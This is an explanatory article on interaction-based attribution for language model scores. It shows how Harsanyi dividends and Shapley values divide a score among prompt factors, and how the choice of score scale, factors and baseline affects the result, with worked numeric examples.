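# Interaction-based attribution for language model scores

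## Why a score may belong to a combination of inputs

Interaction-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single number that a language model produces, such as the probability it gives to an answer. The investigator measures that number repeatedly with different parts of the input present, then divides it among individual parts and combinations of parts. Combinations matter because parts of a prompt often act jointly. For example, two words can form an idiom, or two documents can state the same fact. A method that gives each part only its own number cannot record these joint effects separately.

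### From text to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Models differ in how they split text into tokens. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that Llama-2-7B splits "Elements" into "Element" and "s", while Qwen3-8B treats it as one token. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Systems that answer questions from retrieved documents work the same way. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the query and the documents as one long token sequence, which the model continues token by token.

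The same calculation gives the probability of an answer that the investigator has fixed in advance. Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second, given the first, a probability of 0.2. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Such products become tiny for long answers, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In this example, the natural logarithms are −0.69 and −1.61, and their sum, −2.30, is the answer's log-probability. A log-probability is never above 0, and it falls without limit as the answer becomes less likely.

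A related scale, the log-odds, has no upper or lower limit. For a probability p, it is log(p/(1−p)), which is 0 when p is one half, about +4 when p is 98.2 per cent, and about −4 when p is 1.8 per cent. Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of the correct next token. The target score is the number the investigator chooses. It can also be a measure other than a probability, such as accuracy on a set of tasks.

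Factors are the parts of the input that can receive credit for the score. A factor can be anything that is present or absent as a unit, such as a word, a sentence, a document or an instruction. The rest of the input is background, which stays the same in every measurement. For example, one question in Qin and colleagues' paper is "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs", with chickens, dogs, frogs and turtles as the options. The factors are the words of the question and of the options, and the background is the answer letters and the other words of the prompt template.

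Removing a factor requires choosing what to leave in its place, which is called the baseline. The baseline may be nothing, a special mask token, neutral text, or a reference embedding, which is a fixed vector that replaces the token's usual vector inside the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that give each feature one number, argues that all such methods make assumptions and that every study should report certain choices, including the baseline. An attribution explains the score on the full input minus the score when the baseline replaces every factor.

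For a set S of factors, the value function v(S) is the target score measured when only the factors in S are present. Two factors, A and B, require four measurements: v(∅) with neither present, v({A}), v({B}) and v({A, B}). The later calculations use only the values of v.

### Two factors and the failure of single numbers

Suppose the target score is the log-odds of a correct answer, and that it is −4 when factors A and B are both absent, a probability of 1.8 per cent. Adding only A or only B leaves the score at −4, but adding both raises it to 0, a probability of 50 per cent. The gains over the baseline are therefore 0 with neither factor, 0 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 4 with both. The factors are complementary because each raises the score only when the other is present.

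Neither removing A from the full input nor adding it to the empty input shows how much of the gain of 4 belongs to A. Removing A, a test often called leave-one-out, lowers the score by 4. Removing B instead also lowers it by 4, and the two drops sum to 8, twice the gain to be explained. Adding either A or B alone to the empty input leaves the score unchanged, which explains none of the gain. Both tests correctly measure changes in the score, but those changes are not A's and B's shares of a total.

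Now let the gains be 0, 4, 4 and 4. Either factor alone produces the full gain, and adding the other changes nothing. The evidence is redundant, as when two documents report the same date. Removal gives 0 for each factor, although removing both would eliminate the full gain of 4. Addition gives 4 for each, which again totals 8, so addition now overcounts and removal undercounts, the reverse of the previous case.

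Splitting the gain evenly, 2 to A and 2 to B, at least gets the total right. But it assigns the same pair of numbers to complementary factors and to redundant ones, and to a pair that does not interact at all:

| Factors | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Cost of removing A from the full input | Gain from adding A alone | Even split | Left over for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
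| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 and 2 | +4 |
| Redundant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 and 2 | −4 |
| Independent | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 |

The two tests agree only when the factors are independent, and only then can two numbers reproduce all four measurements. No two numbers can do so in the complementary case. If a is A's number and b is B's, the single-factor measurements require a = 0 and b = 0, but the joint measurement requires a + b = 4.

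The last column of the table gives the interaction, which is the joint gain minus the two separate gains. It belongs to the pair rather than to either factor alone. An interaction is positive when the factors depend on each other to raise the score, and negative when their separate gains overlap and adding them would count the same gain twice. The order of an interaction is the number of factors involved, so this one has order two.

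### Combinations in language

Idioms are a clear example of complementary words. Qin and colleagues use the sentence "He is a green hand", where "green hand" means a beginner. Neither word has that meaning alone, since "green" is a colour and "hand" is usually a part of the body. If the target score measures how strongly the model favours the meaning "beginner", the interaction between the two words should raise the score, and masking either word removes that effect. A real model is unlikely to return exactly 0, 0, 0 and 4. "Hand" can also mean a worker, so it may raise the score slightly by itself, but most of the effect should come from the pair.

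A combination can include more than two words. For the question about animals that do not lay eggs, Qin and colleagues report an effect of 0.62 for the pair "lay" and "eggs" and one of 0.52 for the four words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs". The second is an interaction of order four, which makes sense because the negation, the activity and the animal favour the right option only together.

With natural text, nobody knows for certain which combinations of inputs a model ought to use. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem with an artificial language, in which a string belongs to the language if its first two symbols are identical and the rest are random. Neither of the first two symbols determines this alone, so the only interaction that matters is the one between them. The researchers trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network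 for sequences, on this language and checked whether various attribution methods ranked that pair above every other. Several methods did so for every test string when the baseline, which stands in for absent symbols, came from sampled strings. One of them, Group Ablation, had a perfect average score of 1.00 with one kind of sampled baseline but only 0.49 with a baseline of zero, which shows that a poor baseline can hide an interaction known to matter.

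### Evidence that appears more than once

Redundancy is at least as common as idiom in the material that language models now receive. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined benchmarks that contain questions about long documents and mark where each answer appears. One question asks for the highest share of voters who saw "more mudslinging than in past elections". The marked answer, 92 per cent, is in a chart on page 7, but the figure also appears in the text of that page and in another chart and another sentence on page 34. Of 154 test questions from one benchmark, 19.5 per cent had an exact copy of the answer outside the marked place.

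The team then ran the removal test on questions that a model had answered correctly when the input stated the fact in more than one place. They first masked the marked region, then every region known to state the fact, and asked the question again each time. With the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 86 per cent of the answers remained correct after the first mask and 31 per cent after the second. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 94 and 53 per cent. Across four models, between 41 and 56 per cent of the answers remained correct without the marked region but failed once all the copies were masked, which is the pattern 0, 4, 4, 4 in real documents. When the fact appeared in a single place, only 11 to 33 per cent of answers remained correct after that region was masked.

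The samples are small, with 25 to 32 questions per model, and a language model did the annotation, with two human reviewers checking 60 questions. Still, the gap between masking one copy of the evidence and masking every copy is too wide to attribute to noise. Some answers stayed the same even with every copy masked. For those questions, the score was already high without the marked evidence, so there was little gain left to divide among the copies.

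Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that a masking test might seem to answer: whether a region is necessary, whether the answer depends on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model used. Masking one region answers the first, and masking every copy answers the second. Neither test shows which copy the model used, and no further calculation on the same measurements can show it. If the gain is 0 with neither copy visible and 4 with A, B or both visible, the measurements for A and B are identical, whichever the model used.

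The factors can also be whole agents, separate copies of a language model that work on a task as a team. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a case with three agents, in which the reference attribution is 3 for A, 11 for B and 0 for C. Leave-one-out gives 0, 8 and 0. If C never changes the score, these figures are consistent with A scoring 6 alone, B scoring 14 alone, and the two scoring 14 together. A adds 6 if it joins first and nothing if it joins after B, which averages to 3. The paper describes its setting as complementary, yet in this case B covers everything that A supplies, so removing A doesn't lower the score. When the researchers gave every agent an identical clone, leave-one-out broke down because the clone could always replace the agent that was removed.

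Real inputs mix the two patterns. *MaxShapley* (2025), which studies search engines that write an answer from several retrieved sources, notes that sources cooperate where their information is complementary and compete where it overlaps. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* argues against treating documents retrieved for the same query as independent, because they are especially likely to overlap. An investigator therefore cannot choose between the removal test and the addition test based on the kind of input, because the same prompt may contain one pair of sources that defeats the removal test and another that defeats the addition test.

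### Players and factors

The tools for this problem come from cooperative game theory, the study of how people who gain by working together might divide the proceeds. *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values* (Dehez, 2015) describes such a game as a set of players and a characteristic function, which gives the amount each group of players, or coalition, can gain without the others. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley derived a single payoff for each player from three axioms in *A value for n-person games* (online 2009). His *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967) describes the payoff as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. In 1959, and again in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game* (1963), John Harsanyi instead gave each coalition a dividend, positive or negative, for its members to share. For two players, the dividend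 is their joint gain minus their separate gains, like the +4 and −4 in the table. Harsanyi showed that dividing every dividend equally among the coalition's members gives Shapley's payoffs. In attribution, the factors are the players, the target score is the gain, and v(S) is the characteristic function. Game theorists set the gain of the empty coalition to zero, which corresponds to subtracting the baseline score.

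Not all of the game theory carries over to language models. Dehez assumes that separate groups never lose by joining forces, which is reasonable for people who are free to stay apart. Redundant factors violate this assumption, as when A and B are worth 4 each and still only 4 together. The formula for the dividends still applies, since it holds for any list of values. But the argument about what a rational player would accept does not apply, because words and documents do not bargain. A division that is fair among partners therefore needs some other justification before it counts as a good description of a model.

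This raises three questions. The first is how to divide a score when there are more than two factors. Ten factors form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and the rules game theorists have proposed differ in how they treat the joint parts. The second is how much computation the division requires, since every v(S) needs its own measurement and each additional factor doubles the number of subsets. The third is what the division offers beyond gradient methods such as integrated gradients, which follow the score along a straight path from the baseline to the input and assign a number to each coordinate but none to any combination.

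## Choosing the factors, the score and what replaces a removed factor

Dividing a score requires first measuring v(S), which means choosing which score to record, which parts of the input count as factors, and what replaces a removed factor. These choices do not change the model, but each can make independent factors appear to interact or make an interaction disappear.

### The score and its scale

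*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a response that the model has already written. It adds up the log-probabilities of the response's tokens under the original prompt, then again with some prompt tokens masked. Both runs use the same response, so each token is conditioned on the same earlier response tokens and only the prompt differs.

The investigator can sum over the whole response or only part of it, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the stored response includes reasoning that copies a date from a document, followed by an answer that repeats the date. Removing the document will hardly change the answer's score, because the model can still read the date in the stored reasoning. It will lower the score of the whole response, because the reasoning tokens that first state the date become less likely.

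*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) uses task performance as the score, whereas Qin and colleagues use the log-odds of one answer token. Liu switches five components of an AI agent on and off and tests all 32 subsets on 100 questions from each of two benchmarks. Task performance is closer to what users care about, but it is a coarse measure. For example, the best subset on a set of school mathematics problems had an accuracy of 0.43, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.53.

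The scale of the score can create an interaction by itself. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the log-odds of a correct answer, starting from −4, and neither affects what the other adds. The same model behaviour then looks different on four scales:

| Score | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.500 | +0.28 |
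| Log-probability | −4.018 | −2.127 | −2.127 | −0.693 | −0.46 |
| Accuracy on one four-option question | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The last column is v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅). In probability, the interaction makes up 0.28 of a total gain of 0.48, because the first step of 2 in log-odds adds only 0.10 to the probability, while the second adds 0.38. The same factors look slightly redundant in log-probability and perfectly complementary in accuracy. Accuracy changes this sharply because when the correct option has a probability of 0.119, at least one of the other three must be more likely, but at 0.5 the correct option is the most likely unless a single wrong option has all of the remaining probability.

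The interaction in probability also depends on the starting log-odds. If the same two factors raise the log-odds from 0 to 4, the probability is 0.500 with neither factor, 0.881 with either one alone and 0.982 with both, so the interaction is −0.28. An investigator working in probabilities would call the pair complementary on a hard question and redundant on an easy one, although the factors add the same amount to the log-odds in both cases.

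The scale also affects the credit that single factors receive. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) took simple regression models with two independent features and computed each feature's Shapley value, its average contribution over all orders of adding the features. They did this for three outputs of the same model: the log-odds, the probability and a yes-or-no decision. When the model leans towards yes on average, a feature at its mean value can have a Shapley value of zero for the log-odds but a positive one for the other two outputs. When the feature is slightly below its mean, its Shapley value for the log-odds has the opposite sign to the other two. This happens partly because Kumar and Chandran represent an absent feature by averaging over the values it could take, so revealing its actual value also removes uncertainty. With one fixed baseline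 and factors that add up in log-odds, as in the table, changing the scale can alter the size of a contribution but cannot reverse its sign.

Log-odds are convenient when contributions have to add up to a valid probability. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) prompt a model for the probability of an event, such as a stroke, with and without a fact about the patient. They convert both answers to log-odds, average the differences over several sets of other facts, and add up the results for all the facts. Any sum of log-odds converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, whereas contributions estimated separately in probability could add up to more than 1.

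The drawback of log-odds is that they magnify changes in probability near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.9999 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, more than the whole gain in the table, yet it would rarely change the answer. Log-odds are therefore better for studying how a model combines evidence, and accuracy for measuring how often users get the right answer. A claim that two factors interact means little if the scale isn't specified.

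### Which parts count as factors

Anything the investigator treats as background is present in every measurement and still influences the result. If B becomes background in the complementary pair, with gains of 0, 0, 0 and 4, A alone raises the score by 4, and the interaction becomes an ordinary effect of A. In the redundant pair, with gains of 0, 4, 4 and 4, treating B as background leaves A with no effect.

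Even the formatting of the background can change the effects. When Qin and colleagues changed "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template around the question about eggs, the effect of the pair "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the effect of the four words "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06, and the model switched to a wrong answer.

Grouping several words into one factor reduces the number of measurements but hides what happens inside the group. If the investigator treats "green hand" as a single factor, the meaning "beginner" counts as an effect of that factor rather than an interaction between the two words. Treating a whole document as one factor can also hide opposite effects. If one sentence raises the score by 3 and another lowers it by 3, with no interaction between them, the document appears irrelevant.

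Grouping also changes how much credit goes to factors outside the group. *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) uses the phrase "raining cats and dogs", where "raining" may count as one word or as two tokens, "rain" and "-ing". Suppose the model responds only to the complete phrase, and every factor gets an equal share of that effect. With the five tokens as factors, "rain" and "-ing" together get two fifths. With the four words as factors, "raining" gets a quarter, and the shares of "cats", "and" and "dogs" each rise from a fifth to a quarter.

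Zheng and colleagues argue that such conflicts are unavoidable because there is no universally accepted way to partition an input. They propose giving a group a share of every interaction that contains all its members, proportional to the group's size. "Rain" and "-ing" would then keep their two fifths. The members' separate Shapley values add up to the group's value plus a remainder, which comes entirely from interactions that contain some but not all of the members. For example, an interaction between "rain" and "outside" that excludes "-ing" would count towards the value of "rain" but not towards the group's. A large remainder is a sign that the members do not act as a unit.

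Liu's factors are five larger components: a planning instruction, a tool interface, a working memory, instructions for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt for self-evaluation after each step. Adding any of these lengthens the context, so an effect of length could look like interference between components. Liu ran a control with matched lengths and concluded that length did not explain the interference.

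Nan and colleagues say that factors should not overlap and should together cover the information the model needs. For free text, a language model proposes a short list of aspects and summarises what the text contains about each, and these summaries become the factors. The list is easy to read, but the attribution explains the response to the summaries rather than to the original text. Removing overlap in advance also leaves little redundancy that would show up as negative interactions.

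### What replaces an absent factor

Deleting a factor also moves the remaining tokens to new positions and may change how the tokenizer splits the surrounding text. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids both problems by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model passes information between positions. The factor's tokens stay in the sequence, but other positions receive no information from them.

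Deletion can also leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning. Without "NOT", the question about eggs becomes "Which one of these animals does lay eggs", and "dogs" changes from the right answer to a wrong one. The score for "dogs" then falls because the model received the opposite question, not because it lacked information about which question to answer.

Replacing characters can also change the tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) examines this in DNABERT-2, which reads DNA as tokens of varying length. Replacing single letters with N raised the average token count for a stretch of 512 letters from 111.5 to 142.3 after 20 replacements and to 445.9 after 300. Changes in the score therefore reflected both the missing evidence and the new tokenization. In ordinary text, the same mechanism could produce an interaction between neighbouring words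 that are unrelated in meaning, because removing one would change how the tokenizer splits the other.

Researchers can avoid this by replacing tokens after tokenization. Qin and colleagues use a mask token. For question text, *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a padding token, which normally fills unused space. Liang and colleagues use the end-of-sequence token, which usually marks where a text stops, and leave every other prompt token in place.

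However, a prompt full of such tokens may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model encountered in training. The score may then be low because the input is unusual, not because information is missing. This can also produce an apparent interaction. If the model can handle one unusual token but not several, removing two factors together may lower the score by more than the sum of the drops from removing each one separately.

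Researchers disagree about whether a mask token solves the problem. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) claims that it removes a word's meaning without introducing out-of-distribution artefacts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which discusses baselines for integrated gradients, argues that this depends on how the model was trained. Its model learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so the mask came to represent missing information. Autoregressive models, which learn only to predict the next token, have no equivalent. The second argument is more convincing for most current language models, because a token acquires its meaning in training.

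*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) compares several ways of removing tokens from the inputs of two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, using the remaining accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered inputs were. Attention masking and mask tokens worked best. On a set of sentences from film reviews, BERT's accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. For RoBERTa, deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than attention masking. Both models had learned to fill in masked words, so the ranking may not hold for models that had not. The paper's preferred solution is to include inputs with missing tokens in training. This makes the altered inputs familiar, but the investigator then explains the retrained model instead of the original.

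Replacing a removed factor with neutral text keeps the input readable. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applies this method to FinBERT, a model that rates the sentiment of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and the baseline sentence, "The company reported financial statement for this year", scored −0.04. The Shapley values were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for the reference to the quarter, which add up to the difference of 0.98. Each value measures the effect of a replacement, so the 0.05 is the effect of writing "earnings" instead of "financial statement".

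Nan and colleagues warn that an apparently neutral word like "unknown" can carry information, and a model may overestimate a person's risk of disease just because a table lists some facts that way. They instead replace removed facts with values from a reference person, such as an age of 40. The contribution of "Age = 79" then measures the difference between being 79 and being 40, so a different reference age would give a different contribution.

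*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) averages its results over deletion, attention masking and mask tokens. For interactions, reporting each result separately would be more useful, because if an interaction appears with only one kind of replacement, the replacement is a likely cause.

### Testing and learning baseline values

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to judge baselines by the interactions they produce. The function (p − 2)(q − 3), which contains a single joint effect, illustrates the reasoning at the input p = 3 and q = 4. The product is zero whenever p is 2 or q is 3. With these values as baselines, the score is 1 when both factors are present and 0 otherwise, so the whole result is one interaction of size 1.

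If the baseline is 1 for both factors, the scores become 2, −2, −1 and 1. Relative to the baseline score of 2, the effect of p is now −4, the effect of q is −3, and their interaction is 6. The Shapley values change from 0.5 each to −1 for p and 0 for q. Ren and colleagues prove that, in functions of this product form, m incorrect baseline values can split one interaction into as many as 2^m terms.

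They turn this into a test by masking random parts of an input and measuring the total strength of the interactions that remain or newly appear. They subtract the strength found in pure noise and divide by the strength in the original input, so a good baseline gives a low ratio. They used 20 images of handwritten digits and 20 small photographs. On the digits, the ratio was 1.17 for a baseline of zero, 0.30 for average pixel values and 0.22 for a baseline their method learned. On the photographs, the ratios were 0.66, 0.80 and 0.12 respectively. Average values did much better than zero on the digits but worse on the photographs, so a baseline that suits one kind of input may not suit another.

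A wrong baseline breaks high-order interactions into lower-order ones, so the learning method adjusts the baseline values to make the low-order effects as weak as possible. Computing every interaction would take too long, so the method penalises the changes that single factors cause when few other factors are present. It recovered at least 98 per cent of the baseline values on 100 synthetic functions with known baselines, and between 87 and 92 per cent on functions from an earlier study.

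The method assumes that the simplest explanation of a model is probably the true one. This is a reasonable way to choose between baselines, but an investigator who selects the baseline that produces the fewest interactions cannot then treat their small number as independent evidence about the model. The experiments covered images, tables and synthetic functions, so they don't show how well learning a baseline would work for text.

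### When the model samples its answers

A fixed response has one log-probability for each prompt, apart from small numerical differences. Some researchers instead score the text a model generates. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same subset of factors can give a different score each time. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects three guarantees of the Shapley value. Efficiency means the contributions add up to the full score minus the baseline score. Symmetry means two factors receive equal values if they make the same difference to every subset. The null-player property means a factor receives zero if it never changes the score.

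In their experiment, each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a factor. To calculate the score, the researchers converted the answers to the shortened list and the full list into vectors and measured how similar they were.

Efficiency fails if the program generates a new model answer each time a score appears in the formula. With two factors, the Shapley value of A is ½[v({A}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({A, B}) − v({B})], and swapping A and B gives the value of B. In their sum, v({A}) appears once with coefficient ½ and once with −½, so it should cancel. But if the answers generated for these two appearances score 0.8 and 0.7, a difference of ½(0.8 − 0.7) = 0.05 remains.

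Symmetry and the null-player property hold only in a form that Naudot and colleagues describe as "if observed, then guaranteed". A symptom receives zero if every recorded score is the same with and without it. When answers are sampled, the scores will rarely all match, even if the symptom has no real influence, so these guarantees are of little use in practice.

Caching restores all three guarantees. The program stores the first score for each subset and reuses it, so the formula works on a fixed set of numbers. For ten factors, this also reduces model calls from 10,240 to 1,024. But the guarantees apply only to the stored scores. An irrelevant symptom can still receive credit if the model happened to word two answers differently, and a new run could give a different result. Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make the model seem less random than it is in use.

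Averaging several answers for each subset makes the contributions more stable and brings them closer to the model's average behaviour. It does not restore efficiency if the program draws new answers each time it needs an average. Storing and reusing each average would restore it, because the formula would again have fixed inputs. Averaging also requires more calls. With 20 answers per subset, ten factors require 20,480 calls.

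The interaction between two factors combines four scores and therefore four random errors, and higher-order interactions combine more. When the score is accuracy on 100 questions, a score near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a pair's interaction is about 0.10, and an interaction of 0.10 would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Using the same questions for every subset can reduce this standard error.

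## Dividing the score with Harsanyi dividends

Once the investigator has fixed the score, the factors and the baseline, they measure v(S) for each subset S of the n factors, which gives 2^n numbers. Adding and subtracting these numbers gives the Harsanyi dividends, one for each subset.

### From one factor to three

The dividend of a combination, a(S), is its score minus the dividends of all the smaller combinations inside it. The empty set contains nothing smaller, so a(∅) = v(∅), the baseline score. The dividend of a single factor is the gain from adding it to the baseline:

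a(A) = v(A) − v(∅)

Here A is short for {A}, and AB will be short for {A, B}. For two factors, the calculation subtracts both single dividends and the baseline score:

a(AB) = v(AB) − a(A) − a(B) − a(∅) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅)

This is the interaction from the two-factor examples, which was +4 for the complementary pair and −4 for the redundant pair. The baseline score has a plus sign because v(A) and v(B) both include it, so subtracting both removes it one time too many.

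A third factor brings three single dividends and three pair dividends to subtract, and after substitution the result is:

a(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(∅)

The score v(A) shows where the signs come from. The dividends of AB and AC each contain −v(A), so subtracting them adds v(A) twice. Subtracting a(A) takes one of these away, which leaves one. In general, a score has a plus sign if its subset lacks an even number of the factors in S, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. For any S, then:

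a(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|L|) v(L), summed over every subset L of S

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2021) treats each dividend as an AND condition, which adds its amount to the total only when all its factors are present. In "sit down and take it easy", for example, "take", "it" and "easy" share a dividend of order three.

In *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023) subtract v(∅) from every score before computing the dividends. This changes only the dividend of the empty set, which becomes 0. Every other dividend adds as many scores as it subtracts, so the constant cancels out.

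### Adding the dividends back up

The dividends inside any subset S add up to the score of that subset:

v(S) = Σ a(L), summed over every subset L of S

We can prove this from the formula with alternating signs by writing out every dividend on the right as a sum of scores and counting how often a given score v(K) occurs. It occurs once for each combination L that contains K and lies inside S, with a plus sign if L has an even number of factors beyond those in K and a minus sign if it has an odd number.

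If K is S itself, the only such L is S, so v(S) occurs once with a plus sign. If K is smaller than S, let x be any factor that is in S but not in K. Each L without x pairs with the one that adds x, and the two cancel because they have opposite signs. Only v(S) is left. For example, if S is ABC and K is A, the combinations are A (plus), AB (minus), AC (minus) and ABC (plus). If x is B, the terms for A and AB cancel, as do those for AC and ABC.

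Ren, Gao and colleagues prove the same result by counting. If S has m factors outside K, the signs add up to (1 − 1)^m, which is 0 unless m is 0.

No other set of coefficients has this property. Suppose the coefficients b(S) add up to the scores in the same way. Then b(∅) = v(∅), and b(A) = v(A) − b(∅) for each single factor A. Each equation adds exactly one new unknown, so the coefficients for pairs are determined next, and so on up to the full set. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) writes the equations as a triangular matrix with ones on the diagonal. Such a matrix always has an inverse, so the result applies to any function of present-or-absent inputs.

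Mathematicians call the step from v to a the Möbius transform, and many machine learning papers use that name. *SPEX* (2025), which explains language models with many input features, uses "Möbius coefficients" and "Harsanyi dividends" as synonyms. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) describes the dividends as the coordinates of a game in the basis of unanimity games. A unanimity game assigns 1 to any group that includes every player in a particular set and 0 to every other group. Any game is a weighted sum of unanimity games, and the dividends are the weights.

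The sum also explains why the addition and removal tests disagreed in the two-factor examples. Adding A to the empty input measures only a(A). Removing A from the full input subtracts every dividend that involves A, including those it shares with other factors. If the investigator removes each factor separately from the full input and adds up the drops in score, a pair's dividend is counted twice and a triple's three times.

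### The main properties

Efficiency follows from applying the sum to the full set of factors. It fixes the total of the dividends of non-empty sets but does not limit their individual sizes. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uses the regression formula 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₁x₃ − 15, with every input equal to 1 and every baseline value equal to 0. The score is −15 at both the baseline and the input. The dividends are 2 for x₁, −3 for x₂ and 1 for the pair x₁ and x₃, which add up to 0.

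Dividends are linear, so if one score is the sum of two others, each of its dividends is the sum of their corresponding dividends. The same holds for averages, so the dividends of a mean score over 100 questions are the means of the dividends for each question. An average interaction near zero can therefore result from a strong positive interaction on some questions and an equally strong negative one on others. Nonlinear changes of scale, such as converting log-odds to probability, do not preserve these sums and can create an interaction.

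By the dummy property, if a factor adds the same amount to the score whatever else is present, its own dividend is that amount, and every larger combination that includes it has a dividend of 0. The null-player property is the case in which that amount is 0. By symmetry, two interchangeable factors have equal dividends, both alone and when each is combined with the same other factors.

None of these properties determines how to divide a dividend among the members of a combination. *Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) calls the dividends of combinations "pots". In its example, a loan applicant gains from having a bank account, from a better credit history, and from a pot that belongs to both changes together. Dividing the pot between the two changes requires a separate decision.

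### Three components of an agent's prompt

Liu's study of agent components provides a complete set of real scores. The agent ran on the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several pieces of information. It could take up to four steps per question. The score was F1, which measures word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 (none) to 1 (a complete match).

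Each component is a block of text in the prompt, and the baseline leaves the block out. The tool-use block (T) defines commands for searching, looking up a keyword and submitting an answer. The structured-reasoning block (SR) asks the model to write down its evidence, the gaps in it, a chain of reasoning and the next step. The reflection block (R) asks the model, after each observation, whether it has learned anything useful and whether it should search differently or answer. Eight of Liu's 32 configurations contain only these three components. The scores below come from one random seed:

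| Components present | F1 | Sum of all smaller dividends | Dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | – | 0.047 |
| T | 0.284 | 0.047 | +0.237 |
| SR | 0.099 | 0.047 | +0.052 |
| R | 0.050 | 0.047 | +0.003 |
| T + SR | 0.217 | 0.336 | −0.119 |
| T + R | 0.212 | 0.287 | −0.075 |
| SR + R | 0.054 | 0.102 | −0.048 |
| T + SR + R | 0.271 | 0.097 | +0.174 |

The third column gives the score expected from the smaller combinations, and the dividend is the measured score minus this expected score. For T and SR, the expected score is 0.047 + 0.237 + 0.052 = 0.336, but the agent scored 0.217, so the dividend is −0.119. The three single dividends add up to 0.292 and the three pair dividends to −0.242. The triple dividend is 0.174, though Liu reports 0.175, presumably from unrounded scores. The total is 0.224, which equals the full score of 0.271 minus the baseline score of 0.047.

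The dividend of T is larger than the whole gain. Some of it may have little to do with searching, because the tool-use block also contains the command for submitting an answer. Liu notes that configurations without T lack this command, which partly explains why they score close to zero.

All three pair dividends are negative. Adding SR to an agent that has only T lowers the score from 0.284 to 0.217. SR adds 0.052 alone, but the pair's dividend is −0.119, which leaves a net loss of 0.067. Redundancy like that between two copies of a fact doesn't explain the negative dividends, because a second copy would leave the score unchanged. Adding one component to another lowers the score when the added component's own gain is smaller than the loss from the pair. By this test, R also lowers the score of an agent that has only T or only SR.

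The low baseline may contribute to these negative values. F1 cannot fall below 0, so a component could lower a score of 0.047 by at most 0.047, but it could lower the score of an agent with tools by much more. If SR and R distract the model, the damage would be much easier to see with T than without it, and the difference would count as an interaction.

The triple has a positive dividend because the three components together score 0.271, while the smaller dividends add up to 0.097. T alone scores higher, at 0.284, so the positive dividend does not make the three components the best choice. The triple's dividend offsets most, but not all, of the loss from the pairs. It is also the least certain of the seven dividends, and Liu calls it exploratory.

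In the removal test on the same agent, by contrast, removing T from the full set of three lowers the score by 0.217, removing SR by 0.059 and removing R by 0.054. These drops add up to 0.330, much more than the gain of 0.224. R alone adds almost nothing to the bare prompt, so nearly all of the drop after its removal comes from dividends it shares with T and SR.

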